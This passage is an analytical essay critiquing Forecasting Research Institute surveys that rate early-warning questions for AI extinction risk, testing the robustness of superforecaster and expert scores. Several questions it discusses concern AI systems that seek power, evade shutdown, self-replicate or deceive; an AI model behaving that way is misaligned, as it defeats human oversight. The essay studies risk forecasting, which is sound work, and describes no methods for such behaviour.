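The superforecasters' average was 1.2% for early nodes and 1.5% for later ones, a difference McCaslin and colleagues don't consider meaningful. The later average is higher only because of CX50, the node on AI systems killing more than a million people without an effective response. Without CX50, it would be 0.6%, half the early average.

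### What this means for early warning

The experts' result is discouraging for anyone who wants to know by 2030 whether the risk is high. If the information from their seven early questions added up, it would remove 4.4% of their uncertainty, about as much as they expected from the human-machine parity exam alone. The actual reduction could be smaller if the answers provide overlapping information, or larger if they are more informative in combination.

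Some questions could give a warning well before their deadlines. ZA50 would resolve as soon as developers shut down a power-seeking system, which could happen next year, and only the reassuring answer has to wait until 2050. An aligned AGI could settle CX70 early, but the alarming answer can't arrive before 2070. VL70 covers the three years after spending on computing reaches $1 trillion, so it could resolve decades before its deadline. VL70 and ZA50 therefore look more useful as warnings than CX70, although CX70 has the highest score.

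How much warning a node gives also depends on when a forecaster expects the danger. FRI asked whether AI would cause extinction before 2100, but not when. An answer in 2070 would come too late to warn someone who thinks the 2040s will be the most dangerous decade, however much it would change her estimate for the rest of the century.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* treats this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance, since the questions that matter most for policy may take decades to resolve. It recommends a portfolio of both questions with clear answers but doubtful relevance and questions that are plainly relevant but hard to settle. It also predicts that forecasters who revise their beliefs over short periods will be more useful than long-range visionaries, because their judgments can guide small, timely policy changes. By that standard, an early node with a score of 1% could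 still be worth watching if somebody can act on it with few resources.

An early node might also be informative because it changes the probability of a later, more informative one. Separate ratings can't show this, because nobody has estimated how likely the later event would be if the earlier one happened.

### The sixteen-combination survey

FRI collected the missing probabilities from seven of the eight superforecasters in February and March 2024, with a follow-up in May. It did not ask the experts because it considered the task too laborious. The survey used the 2030 nodes on administrative disempowerment (CX30) and extinction-level pathogens (CQ30), together with CX50 and ZA50.

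FRI chose the nodes with the highest POM and POM-z scores in each period, with one exception. VL70 had the highest POM-z score in the later period, but FRI chose ZA50 because ZA50's POM score was about three times as high and it won more of its comparisons. This left the tree without a node on whether alignment is difficult.

Four yes-or-no nodes have 16 possible combinations of outcomes. Each forecaster received a spreadsheet with her earlier answers at the top and the 16 scenarios below, in randomly ordered blocks. For each scenario, she gave its probability and the probability of extinction if it occurred. The scenario probabilities had to sum to 100%, and FRI showed her the overall extinction risk her answers implied. Afterwards, she could revise her probabilities for the individual nodes. A full set of scenario answers contains 31 independent numbers, compared with nine for four separately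 rated nodes.

FRI published a simplified tree that merges the 16 scenarios into four, according to whether the events at the pathogen and mass-death nodes happened. The table shows the results from that tree alongside those for the best and worst of the original 16 scenarios.

| What happens | Multiplier | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| All four events | 10.7 | about 10% |
| Pathogens and mass deaths, with or without the other two | 6.6 | 6.21% |
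| Baseline, before any answer | 1 | 0.94% |
| Neither pathogens nor mass deaths | about 0.5 | about 0.5% |
| None of the four | 0.3 | about 0.3% |

Even if all four events happened, the superforecasters' average would be about 10%, well below the experts' starting point of 16.8%.

The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance to the branch with both pathogens and mass deaths. Multiplying that by the 6.21% risk on that branch gives 0.175%, about 19% of the baseline risk of 0.94%. That is a large share for such an unlikely branch, but most of the risk lies on other branches.

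The superforecasters' earlier ratings, which put the pathogen node at 39% and the mass-death node at 6%, give a rough idea of where the rest of the risk lies. If those probabilities still held, neither event would happen in about 58% of futures, and those futures would contain about 29% of the risk. Futures with only one of the two events would contain another 52%. Learning whether each event happens would then remove roughly 5% of the uncertainty in the group's combined forecast.

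The pathogen node would also be a poor early warning of mass deaths. On the same assumptions, a yes in 2030 would raise the chance of CX50 from 6% to about 7%, and a no would lower it to about 5%. The small change makes sense because CX50 requires AI systems to kill people when no human in control intended it, and biologists' views on pathogens are weak evidence of that.

### Why the baseline rose from 0.25% to 0.94%

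Most of the increase since the main survey came from the two superforecasters who raised their estimates, one from 1% to 4.2% and the other from 0.1% to 0.4%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that either events in the intervening months or thinking through the scenarios could have changed the forecasters' minds. If thinking through the scenarios did, the July 2023 estimates were less stable than they seemed, and so were the POM scores that FRI calculated from them.

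The revisions don't explain the whole increase. The eight estimates in the main survey summed to about 2%. After the revisions, with one person missing, the remaining seven could sum to at most about 5.5%, which would average just below 0.8%. The 4.2% estimate makes up at least three-quarters of that sum.

The rest of the increase apparently comes from how FRI combined the answers. For each scenario, it averaged the forecasters' probabilities and, separately, their conditional extinction risks. It then multiplied the two averages and added up the results. This can produce a group estimate higher than the average of the individual ones, as in an invented case where extinction is possible in only one scenario:

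| | Chance of the scenario | Extinction risk in it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Second forecaster | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Average of each column | 11% | 25.5% | 0.6% |
| Product of the first two averages | | | 2.8% |

The overall risk is inflated because the forecaster who thinks the scenario most dangerous also thinks it least likely. FRI could have avoided this by weighting each forecaster's conditional risk by the probability she gave the scenario. The group's risk in the invented scenario would then be about 5.5%, and its overall risk would stay at 0.6%. Anyone can recalculate the tree this way from FRI's spreadsheets.

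The method of averaging also helps explain why CX50 alone multiplied the superforecasters' estimates by 23 on average in the supplementary survey that followed the main one, while all four events together multiplied the risk by only 10.7. The 23 is an average of each person's multiplier, so someone who went from 0.1% to 10% would count as 100. In the combinations survey, FRI divided the group's average risk in a scenario by the group's baseline. The person at 4.2% has a large influence on that baseline and could not raise an estimate more than about 24-fold without exceeding 100%.

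The percentages in the tree are very rough. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who worked on the study, says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of unlikely events. The skeptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, mainly superforecasters, gave only a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, although that includes outcomes other than extinction.

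### Why the experts' diagram is not a true tree

FRI also published a diagram for the experts, with CX30 for 2030, ZA50 for 2050 and CX70 for 2070. It resembles the superforecasters' tree, but FRI did not ask the experts about combinations of nodes. Each expert rated a random selection of nodes, and many would not have seen all three. According to its forum post, FRI multiplied the group's average estimate of 17% by the average relative risk for each node.

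Each pair of branches in the diagram is therefore a separate comparison with the same starting estimate. It would be a mistake to multiply the effects along a path, because the nodes probably overlap. An expert who had already seen AI systems shut large numbers of people out of elections or bank accounts might learn less from a later shutdown of a power-seeking system. Multiplying the effects of three bad answers would ignore any such overlap and raise the experts' estimate about fourfold (1.9 × 1.4 × 1.5), to 67%.

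This shortcut can produce impossible probabilities. The superforecasters' average multipliers for the four nodes in the combinations survey, taken from the main and supplementary surveys, multiply to about 1,400. Multiplying their original estimate of 0.25% by that figure would give a probability of extinction of about 350%.

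## How to test whether the ranking is more than noise

Only seven or eight superforecasters and four to six experts rated each question, so the ranking could be noise even though the superforecasters' scores range widely, from 6.34% down to 0.02%. In its forum reply, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) said it was wary of reading too much into any particular number from so few experts. The published data allow four checks: whether the differences between nodes are statistically significant, whether the order depends on single raters, whether the same people give the same answers twice, and whether the nodes do better than questions that were easier to find.

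### Significance

McCaslin and colleagues compared the nodes' mean POM scores (the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about AI extinction that a node's answer should remove) and found no significant difference between any two nodes in either group. After correction for multiple comparisons, nearly every p-value was 1. The lowest was .638, for the experts' comparison of no aligned AGI by 2070 (CX70) with failing social institutions (HS50), even though CX70's mean was nearly 60 times as high as HS50's.

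This was a very hard test to pass. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, and the superforecasters' eight questions for 2030 make 28 pairs. Suppose all eight superforecasters had scored one question above another. If the two questions were equal, such unanimity would happen less than 1% of the time, but the corrected p-value would be about .22.

A lead that comes from one rater is even less likely to reach significance. If one superforecaster accounts for the whole difference between two nodes and each of the other seven gives both nodes the same score, a standard paired t-test gives a p-value of about .35 before any correction, however large that one person's score is. The nodes with the highest means depend most on single raters, so a test of means was unlikely to confirm their lead. The result shows only that ratings from 19 people can't establish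 the nodes' order, and the nodes may still differ in how informative they are.

Comparisons between whole sets of questions use more ratings, and two of them had p-values below .05. The experts found later questions more informative than early ones (p = .043), and the superforecasters found the 2030 tree nodes more informative than popular questions from forecasting platforms (p = .025). McCaslin and colleagues made at least four such comparisons. The same correction, applied for four comparisons, would raise these p-values to about .17 and .10, so I would call both results suggestive.

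### Removing the extreme raters

The administrative disempowerment node (CX30) ranks first among the superforecasters' 2030 nodes, with a mean of 3.55% across eight scores. One forecaster's score was 25%, and the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

A fair comparison would remove the same forecaster from the other nodes too. McCaslin and colleagues report that this forecaster gave 1.2% to the node on extinction-level pathogens (CQ30), so CQ30's mean would stay at about 1.4%, nearly three times CX30's. CX30 would lose first place and would probably also fall behind the nodes on deep learning revenue (VL30) and deceptive AI (ZD30).

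FRI kept such answers because an apparent outlier in a small group may represent a faction in a larger population. That's a reasonable argument for keeping the rating, but the faction's size is still unknown. One person in a group of eight is statistically compatible with a faction of anywhere from 0.3% to 53% of similar forecasters. If everyone in the faction scored CX30 at 25% and everyone else at 0.5%, the population's mean could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 13%.

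FRI's "pairwise wins" statistic gives only limited protection against outliers. If its simulation draws as many raters as there were originally, with replacement, each rater appears in about 66% of the samples. The node on mass deaths with an ineffectual response (CX50) won 67% of its comparisons, almost exactly what we would expect if it won whenever the sample included its one enthusiastic rater and lost otherwise. Without that rater, CX50 might be near the bottom of the later nodes. CX30 won 83%, so it probably won about half of its comparisons in samples without its outlying rater.

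The experts' ratings of CX30 hold up better. The experts also had an outlier, who gave the event a 5% chance and thought it would triple the risk of extinction. At the group's average starting estimate, those answers would score about 3.5%, leaving the other four experts with a mean of about 0.7%. Without the outlier, CX30 would fall behind AI autonomous purchasing (EX30) and ZD30 on the mean. But its average POM-z score, which compares each node with the same rater's other nodes, was 0.94. A rater's z-score for one of six questions can't exceed about 2.2, so the other four experts must have averaged at least 0.6. They found CX30 more informative than most of what they rated, even if it wouldn't have changed their estimates much.

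### Asking the same people twice

The superforecasters rated most of the nodes twice. The first rating took about a minute, and the second, made at least two months later, took about 20 minutes. The table compares the mean scores.

| Node | Quick score | Careful score |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 2030** | | |
| Administrative disempowerment (CX30) | 0.26% | 3.55% |
| Deep learning revenue (VL30) | 0% | 1.68% |
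| Extinction-level pathogens (CQ30) | 7.84% | 1.37% |
| Deceptive AI (ZD30) | 1.32% | 0.98% |
| AI in nuclear arms (HB30) | 1.66% | 0.68% |
| AI arms race (NG30) | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| AI autonomous purchasing (EX30) | 0.0002% | 0.02% |
| **After 2030** | | |
| Mass deaths, ineffectual response (CX50) | 6.82% | 6.34% |
| Power-seeking shutdown (ZA50) | 1.71% | 1.59% |
| High investment, low safety indicators (VL70) | 0.38% | 0.54% |
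| No aligned AGI (CX70) | 0.71% | 0.37% |
| AI executives or research productivity (EX50) | 0.56% | 0.26% |
| Failing social institutions (HS50) | 0.004% | 0.26% |

For the 2030 nodes, the correlation between individual quick and careful scores was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.31. Only two of the seven people with data for both rounds had correlations above 0.8, and the other five had correlations near zero or slightly below it. VL30 moved from last place to second between rounds.

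One forecaster caused much of the change at the top. This person raised CX30's score from 1.8% in the quick round to 25% in the careful round, and lowered CQ30's from 43% to 1.2%. McCaslin and colleagues think a change in CQ30's wording may explain the drop. The quick-round version still had placeholders for the virus's infectiousness and fatality rate, and was about whether groups like al-Qaeda before 2001 could afford to make the virus. Without this forecaster, CQ30's quick-round score would have been about 2%, close to its careful-round score.

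CX30's wording didn't change, so that explanation doesn't apply to it. The same forecaster also accounted for nearly all of its quick score, which gives FRI's faction argument some support. This person apparently found CX30 more informative than the others did both times, but the score rose about 14-fold.

The later nodes seem far more stable, with a correlation of 0.99, but a few extreme answers can produce a correlation that high. Suppose one rater had scored CX50 at 48% and then at 44%, enough to account for CX50's whole mean in each round. If the other 41 pairs of scores were unrelated and varied by about one percentage point, the overall correlation would still be about 0.98. For the four nodes that averaged below 1%, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4. CX50 and ZA50 did rank first and second in both rounds, though CX50 owed its place to a single respondent each time.

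None of this measures reliability cleanly, because a person who thinks for 20 minutes should sometimes change her mind, and her new answer may be better than her snap judgment. The raters' average probability for the events also rose in the careful round, from 24% to 31% for the 2030 nodes and from 19% to 28% for the later ones. To separate reconsideration from noise, FRI would have to repeat the 20-minute ratings without showing people their earlier answers.

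### The experts' subsets and their proxies

FRI has only one round of ratings from the experts, and each expert rated only a random three or six of the 13 questions. The ratings per question add up to 63, which is what we would get if ten experts rated six questions and one rated three. In that case, any two questions had only about two raters in common, on average. The difference between CX70's score of 14.71% and VL70's 10.19% is therefore mostly a comparison between different people's ratings.

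The five proxies, who stood in for the experts when FRI chose the questions, poorly predicted the experts' views on the early nodes. For 2030, their ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' POM scores and a slight negative one with POM-z. EX30, the random pick from the bottom half, came second of seven among the experts. That alone is weak evidence, since a question placed at random would finish in the top two 29% of the time. Together with the negative correlations, it suggests that the filter for 2030 didn't select the questions these experts would have found most informative.

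The proxies did better on the later nodes, where their ranking agreed moderately with the experts' scores (a correlation of about 0.4 for POM and 0.5 for POM-z). HS50, picked at random from the bottom half, also came last. So the experts' preference for CX70 and VL70 has some support from people who knew the field, although those people also helped put both nodes on the list.

### How reliable are conditional forecasts?

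Every POM score depends on how well a forecaster can say what she would believe if something happened. McCaslin and colleagues admit that nobody knows how accurately people can do this. The incoherent answers that FRI sent back for revision add to the doubt, because a forecaster can repair such an answer in several ways and the score depends heavily on which one she chooses.

Take the earlier example of a forecaster who puts extinction at 0.1%, thinks a node 20% likely, and wants to raise her estimate to 1% if it happens. She could fix her answers in any of these ways:

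| Repair | POM score |
|---|---|
| Keep the node at 20%, lower the conditional estimate to 0.5% | 20.4% |
| Lower the node to 5%, keep the conditional estimate at 1% | 10.5% |
| Keep the node at 20%, lower the conditional estimate to 0.2% | 1.3% |

All three are coherent, and her original answers give no reason to prefer one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a similar problem with forecasts by language models. If two forecasts are inconsistent, at least one is wrong, but forcing them to agree may improve one while making the other worse. The paper proposes reconciling them using the evidence and reasoning behind each, but FRI's published scores don't include that reasoning.

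Experiments on human reasoning give another reason for doubt. What you expect to believe after learning something should match what you believe once you learn it. *Contingent Belief Updating*, by Aina, Amelio and Brütt, uses this standard to study how people reason about information they haven't yet received. In the later version (2024), they found that people treated hypothetical signals as less informative and had particular difficulty when signals were asymmetric. If FRI's raters did the same, the many multipliers of exactly 1 might understate how much a real event would change their beliefs. That would lower the scores, though it need not change their order.

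Other research found errors in the opposite direction. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) studied forecasts of the results of 100 research projects. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast was still quite predictive of the real effect. Expertise in a field didn't make them more accurate, and the more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. Predicting an experiment's result differs from predicting one's own future beliefs, but these results suggest that a group's average might identify the more important nodes even if the sizes of its updates are wrong.

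Professional economic forecasters seem to account for conditions reasonably well. *Evaluating the conditionality of judgmental forecasts* (Berge, Chang and Sinha, 2019) examined how three sets of forecasts incorporated interest-rate projections into predictions for the rest of the economy and found no strong evidence of systematic bias. But economists can watch interest rates and growth change many times in a career, while nobody has had similar practice with human extinction from AI.

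*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that one can check a conditional forecast only for the condition that occurs. If CX30 resolves no, nobody will learn whether 10% was a sensible estimate for the world in which it resolved yes. *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*, which looks back at forecasts conditional on the 2020 US election, suggests as a rule of thumb giving little weight to a gap between two conditional forecasts if it is smaller than the method's usual error. Nobody knows the usual error for forecasts of extinction by 2100, but many of the superforecasters' gaps are a fraction of a percentage point.

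McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models might make the method cheaper by generating or filtering questions. If models also supplied the ratings, those ratings would have similar problems. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) found that the coherence of language models' probability forecasts depended on details of the prompt, and that most additions of irrelevant context made it worse. Averaging several forecasts improved coherence only modestly.

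### Are the nodes better than popular questions?

Even if the ranking is noisy in its details, its questions could still be better than those available elsewhere. FRI tested this by comparing the tree nodes with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. According to the superforecasters' ratings, the average tree node for 2030 was nine times as informative as the average platform question (p = .025), and the later nodes were eleven times as informative (p = .10). Nine of the 13 tree nodes scored above all ten platform questions.

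The early result depends only partly on CX30's outlier rating. Without that rating, the advantage would be about sixfold. The median 2030 node's score is also more than ten times that of the median platform question. The later result is weaker. Without CX50, the advantage falls from elevenfold to about fivefold.

A more serious objection is that FRI had already picked most of these nodes for their high scores, whereas it picked the platform questions mainly for the number of people who engaged with them. The superforecasters who did the final rating had also supplied many of the quick ratings. The two nodes that FRI drew at random from the bottom half, EX30 and HS50, averaged 0.14%, compared with 0.12% for the ten platform questions. Those two nodes presumably understate what a typical interview question would score, but they are the only interview questions in the survey that weren't chosen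 for their high ratings.

This objection is weaker for the 2030 nodes, because their quick scores hardly predicted their careful ones, so choosing nodes by quick score shouldn't have inflated the careful scores very much. The filter may still have removed many questions that everyone found useless. We can't tell from the correlation, which covers only the nodes that FRI later rated with care. The objection is stronger for the later nodes, because the same raters put CX50 and ZA50 at the top in both rounds.

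FRI concedes that it "should not be surprising" that a deliberate search for informative questions finds more informative ones than platforms do. Platforms mostly try to produce accurate forecasts and let people choose what to forecast, so their popular questions tend to be important or interesting in themselves. McCaslin and colleagues looked at the top five questions on Metaculus in July 2024 and thought only one, about AI winning a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad, was interesting mainly as a sign of something else.

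Differences in subject also account for some of the advantage. FRI collected 265 platform questions about AI and sorted them into the same categories as the 75 from its interviews. A question could belong to more than one category.

| Category | Interview questions | Platform questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities and investment | 59% | 72% |
| Social, political and economic | 39% | 49% |
| Alignment | 33% | 18% |
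| Harms from AI | 33% | 10% |

The ten platform questions in the survey were even less varied. Seven were about capabilities, two about politics or public opinion, one about alignment, and none about harm, yet the superforecasters' two highest-scoring nodes were both about harm. Among capability milestones alone, most of the interview questions' advantage disappears. The two from the interviews, EX30 and EX50, average 0.14%, and the seven from the platforms average 0.10%.

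Popular questions aren't the platforms' best questions, either. One of the 265 is about whether an AI malfunction will cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032, which is nearly identical to half of an interviewee's node (PV50), but it wasn't popular enough for the survey. If it had been included and the superforecasters had rated it highly, that would have meant anyone could find an informative question by searching a website for the right subject. Such a search wouldn't always work, though. When one member of FRI's team compared 31 interview prompts about alignment with the platform questions, only two were mostly or wholly covered by an existing question, and prompts about what AI developers think of alignment had hardly any equivalent.

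The platform comparison also used only the superforecasters' ratings. The experts rated two platform questions, and they rated one of them, human-machine parity by 2040 (STQ247), above three of the five later tree nodes, making it about as informative to them as a typical question from the interviews.

A language model asked to write informative questions would be a less labor-intensive baseline. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025), a repost of the essay discussed earlier, describes a contest between people and a model at a 2023 forecasting conference. Half the room wrote questions that might bear on a distant outcome, such as the share of married couples worldwide who will be same-sex in 2050. The other half judged these alongside questions from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average, the judges found the model's questions more informative.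 The contest was tiny and the human writers had little time, but FRI's method would need to beat such a baseline to justify an hour with each expert and a team of eight writers.

### Which findings survive

| Finding | Significant? | Without the extreme rater? | On repetition? | Against platform questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CX30 is the superforecasters' best 2030 node | No | No | No, fourth in the quick round | Still ahead of all ten, at about 0.5% |
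| CX50 is their best node overall | No | Probably not | Yes, because of one rater | Probably depends on that rater |
| ZA50 is among their most informative nodes | No | Yes | Yes | Ahead of all ten |
| CQ30 is among their most informative 2030 nodes | No | Yes | Yes, though the wording changed | Ahead of all ten |
| CX70 is the experts' best node | No | Probably | Not tested | Ahead of the two they rated |
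| The experts learn more from later questions | p = .043, uncorrected | Yes | Not tested | Not applicable |

Of the superforecasters' nodes, I would trust ZA50 most. It never ranks first by mean score, but several people twice found it informative. The advantage over popular platform questions also looks real for 2030, if we credit it to the whole process of interviewing, filtering and choosing different subjects rather than to the interviews alone.

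## The questions that a second study found most informative

In April and May 2023, shortly before the main survey on the trees, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the adversarial collaboration through which it recruited the trees' raters. For eight weeks, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk debated it and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. All but one of the questions had a 2030 deadline. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

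The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had all put AI extinction below 1% in FRI's earlier tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This covers extinction and any collapse in which the population stays below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

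Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI also considered events that experts had proposed for the trees. It turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute "flash" forecasts. It then collected hour-long forecasts on four questions, three of which were reworked flash questions.

### How far the groups moved

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, as some raised their estimates and others lowered them. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to the policy response to AI that spring.

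Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and afterwards each group could summarize the other's arguments well. It also isn't unusual for such projects to change few minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said they had updated their beliefs somewhat, 24% said they hadn't, and about 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas FRI's participants mostly had each other's arguments, which contained little new evidence about what AI would do.

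### What each group would learn most from

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by median value of information (VOI), which is how much a question's answer should change a forecaster's belief. The table shows each group's top 2030 questions and their median POM scores, which give VOI as a share of its maximum. Each median was calculated separately, so the numbers in the same row may come from different people.

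| Question, by 2030 | Chance of yes | Estimate after yes | Estimate after no | POM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skeptics** | | | | |
| Median superforecaster from the earlier tournament puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters give at least a 90% chance that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| AI intentionally changes or heavily influences an election result, without human direction | 0.3% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.03% |
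| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI system | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.04% |
| The US and China belong to an intergovernmental AI safety body | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| **Concerned participants** | | | | |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI catastrophe | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |
| Two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.04% |
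| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment exists that most people who have studied it carefully accept | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 1.51% |

FRI named the evaluation question "ARC Evals" after the organization now called METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question ranks eighth on the skeptics' list by VOI but second by POM score, at 0.90%, so it would be a leading question for both groups on the measure that FRI used for the trees.

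Each group's top question is about whether people it trusts will change their minds. FRI thinks the participants would take such a change mainly as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared. They wouldn't trust the other side in the same way. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question on alignment researchers would not have changed their estimates at all. The scores overstate how useful these questions are for early warning. A survey in 2030 could show that superforecasters had become worried, but somebody would still have to find out why.

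The groups' medians don't show how much people within each group disagreed. When FRI picks the best question separately for each person, the median score is 9.53% for the skeptics and 5.29% for the concerned participants. The skeptics' figure is about eight times the median score of their best shared question. Many skeptics therefore expected to learn a good deal from at least one question, but they disagreed about which one. Both figures are inflated, because the highest of more than 30 rough ratings per person is likely to include some upward error.

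### Which questions would bring the groups together

FRI also calculated the value of discrimination (VOD), or how much a question's answer should reduce a disagreement, for all 121 pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. ARC Evals, counting its flash version, was the best question for 49 pairs, and no other question was best for more than seven. The table gives the median share of a pair's disagreement that each question should remove. A negative figure means the pair should expect to disagree more.

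| Question | Skeptics: chance of yes | Concerned: chance of yes | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | 1% | 25% | 5.35% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | 5% | 20% | 2.81% |
| War between major powers | 2% | 11.5% | 2.11% |
| Shutdown of a power-seeking system | 5% | 30% | 2.01% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 2% | 43% | −5.34% |
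| The US implements at least four of twelve proposed AI policies | 15% | 65% | −7.10% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | 3% | 20% | −10.33% |

The 5.35% for ARC Evals comes from the forecasts of a skeptic whom FRI calls Blake, who started at 0.20%, and a concerned participant it calls Yael, who started at 22.9%. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's to 0.22%, widening the gap from 22.7 to about 30 percentage points. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4%, Blake's would hardly change, and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Blake put the chance that evaluators would find these abilities at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which FRI's formula combines into 22%.

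Rosenberg and colleagues say the pair should then expect a gap of 21.48 points. They seem to have reduced the original gap by 5.35%, although VOD doesn't measure disagreement in percentage points. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7, so the best question they found should bring this pair about one point closer.

Even that point depends on whose probability is right. If Yael is right that a yes is 31.5% likely, the possible rise and fall in her forecast balance out, and the question won't narrow the disagreement on average. If Blake's 15% is right, the question should remove nearly a tenth of the disagreement. The expected convergence comes from the chance that Yael overestimates the likelihood of bad news, in which case her forecast should fall on average.

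This explains most of the table. When a concerned participant thinks an alarming event is more likely than the skeptic does, the question tends to bring the two closer. When she expects more good news than the skeptic does, as with the policies or the alignment researchers, she is more likely to be disappointed, and the gap tends to widen. The participants disagreed about whether economic growth would be good or bad news, which may be why it looks like an exception. Of the eleven concerned participants, five thought such growth would raise the risk and six thought it would lower it, partly because it would suggest that people could control very powerful AI.

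### Comparing the two rankings by kind of event

According to FRI, less worried people in both projects valued questions about concrete harm, while more worried people valued questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. The next table lists the highest median POM score in each category of the collaboration's 2030 questions, as a test of this finding. For ARC Evals, it uses the hour-long forecasts.

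| Kind of event | Skeptics' best question | Concerned participants' best question |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted people change their minds | Superforecasters, 1.15% | Alignment researchers, 2.43% |
| Dangerous abilities in AI systems | ARC Evals, 0.90% | ARC Evals, 1.35% |
| Lethal technology | Extinction-capable technology, 0.45% | Extinction-capable technology, 0.00% |
| Harm from AI | Election influence, 0.03% | 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within three days, 0.41% |
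| AI capabilities | AI writes and deploys better AI unasked, 0.03% | 10,000 lines of bug-free code, 0.48% |
| Alignment research | Theoretical solution, 0.01% | Theoretical solution, 1.51% |
| Government action | Intergovernmental safety body, 0.03% | Intergovernmental safety body, 0.71% |
| War between major powers | 0.00% | 2.04% |

The concerned participants' interest in alignment matches the trees, where the experts' top two nodes were also about alignment. Their interest in capabilities is less clear from their scores. The ordinary milestones all score below 0.5%, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that progress in many capabilities did not make for strong questions. The growth question fits FRI's description better, with a median score of 8.93% among the concerned participants, but its deadline is 2070. The experts who rated the trees also learned more from questions with later deadlines.

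The skeptics' supposed preference for questions about concrete harm is weaker still. Their median score for the question on 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage was only 0.01%. A sequence of growing disasters would have raised the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but the median skeptic thought such a sequence only 0.25% likely by 2030. The two harm nodes at the top of the superforecasters' ranking of the trees each had a high mean because of a single rater, whereas FRI ranked the collaboration's questions by median.

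The studies match most closely on lethal technology. Superforecasters ranked the tree node on extinction-level pathogens (CQ30) much higher than experts did. In the collaboration, the corresponding question ranked second for the skeptics but had no informational value for the median concerned participant.

The node on shutting down a power-seeking system (ZA50) appears in both studies with the same list of seven behaviors. The collaboration's version has a 2030 deadline instead of 2050 and requires a system that cost $10 million instead of $5 million. That version's median score among the skeptics was 0.04%, far below ZA50's mean of 1.59% among the superforecasters. The shorter deadline probably explains part of the difference, since the skeptics gave the event a 5% chance by 2030 and the superforecasters gave it 38% by 2050.

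The collaboration also rated several kinds of good news missing from the tree survey. One was the creation of the proposed intergovernmental body that would include the United States and China (MD40). The question of whether it would exist by 2030 was about as informative to the skeptics as the one about AI influencing an election, and more informative to the concerned participants than the one about the 10,000-death incident. If the body were created, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 17%.

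An international pause in AI development of at least six months would have lowered that participant's estimate much more, to 9%, but it scored 0.27% because the group thought it only 5% likely. A US requirement to test AI systems before deployment scored zero with the median person in both groups, although the concerned participants thought it 80% likely and the skeptics 10%.

### Does the difficulty of alignment explain the pattern?

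McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the groups value different questions because they disagree about how hard alignment will be. Someone who thinks it may be very hard will learn a lot from progress or failure on it, while a skeptic who expects people to solve it in time will start worrying only when AI causes visible trouble.

The collaboration asked about different routes to extinction by 2100, which partly tests whether expectations about alignment explain the disagreement. If they do, the groups should differ most on whether AI systems will cause extinction on their own, and much less on whether people will deliberately use AI to cause it.

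| Route to extinction by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptical median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |

The ratios fit the explanation, but it doesn't account for the 17-fold difference over misuse, because an AI system that helps its user kill people may be doing what the user wants. The skeptics consider misuse the most likely route, while the concerned participants consider it the least likely, which helps explain why lethal technology matters to one group and not the other.

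The skeptics also doubted that AI could kill everyone, even if it tried. One of them gave a 15% chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction, yet no skeptic's final estimate of an existential catastrophe was above 2%. The median skeptic put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 1%, roughly eight times the group's estimate for existential catastrophe. The concerned participants put the same chance at 32%, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the disagreement.

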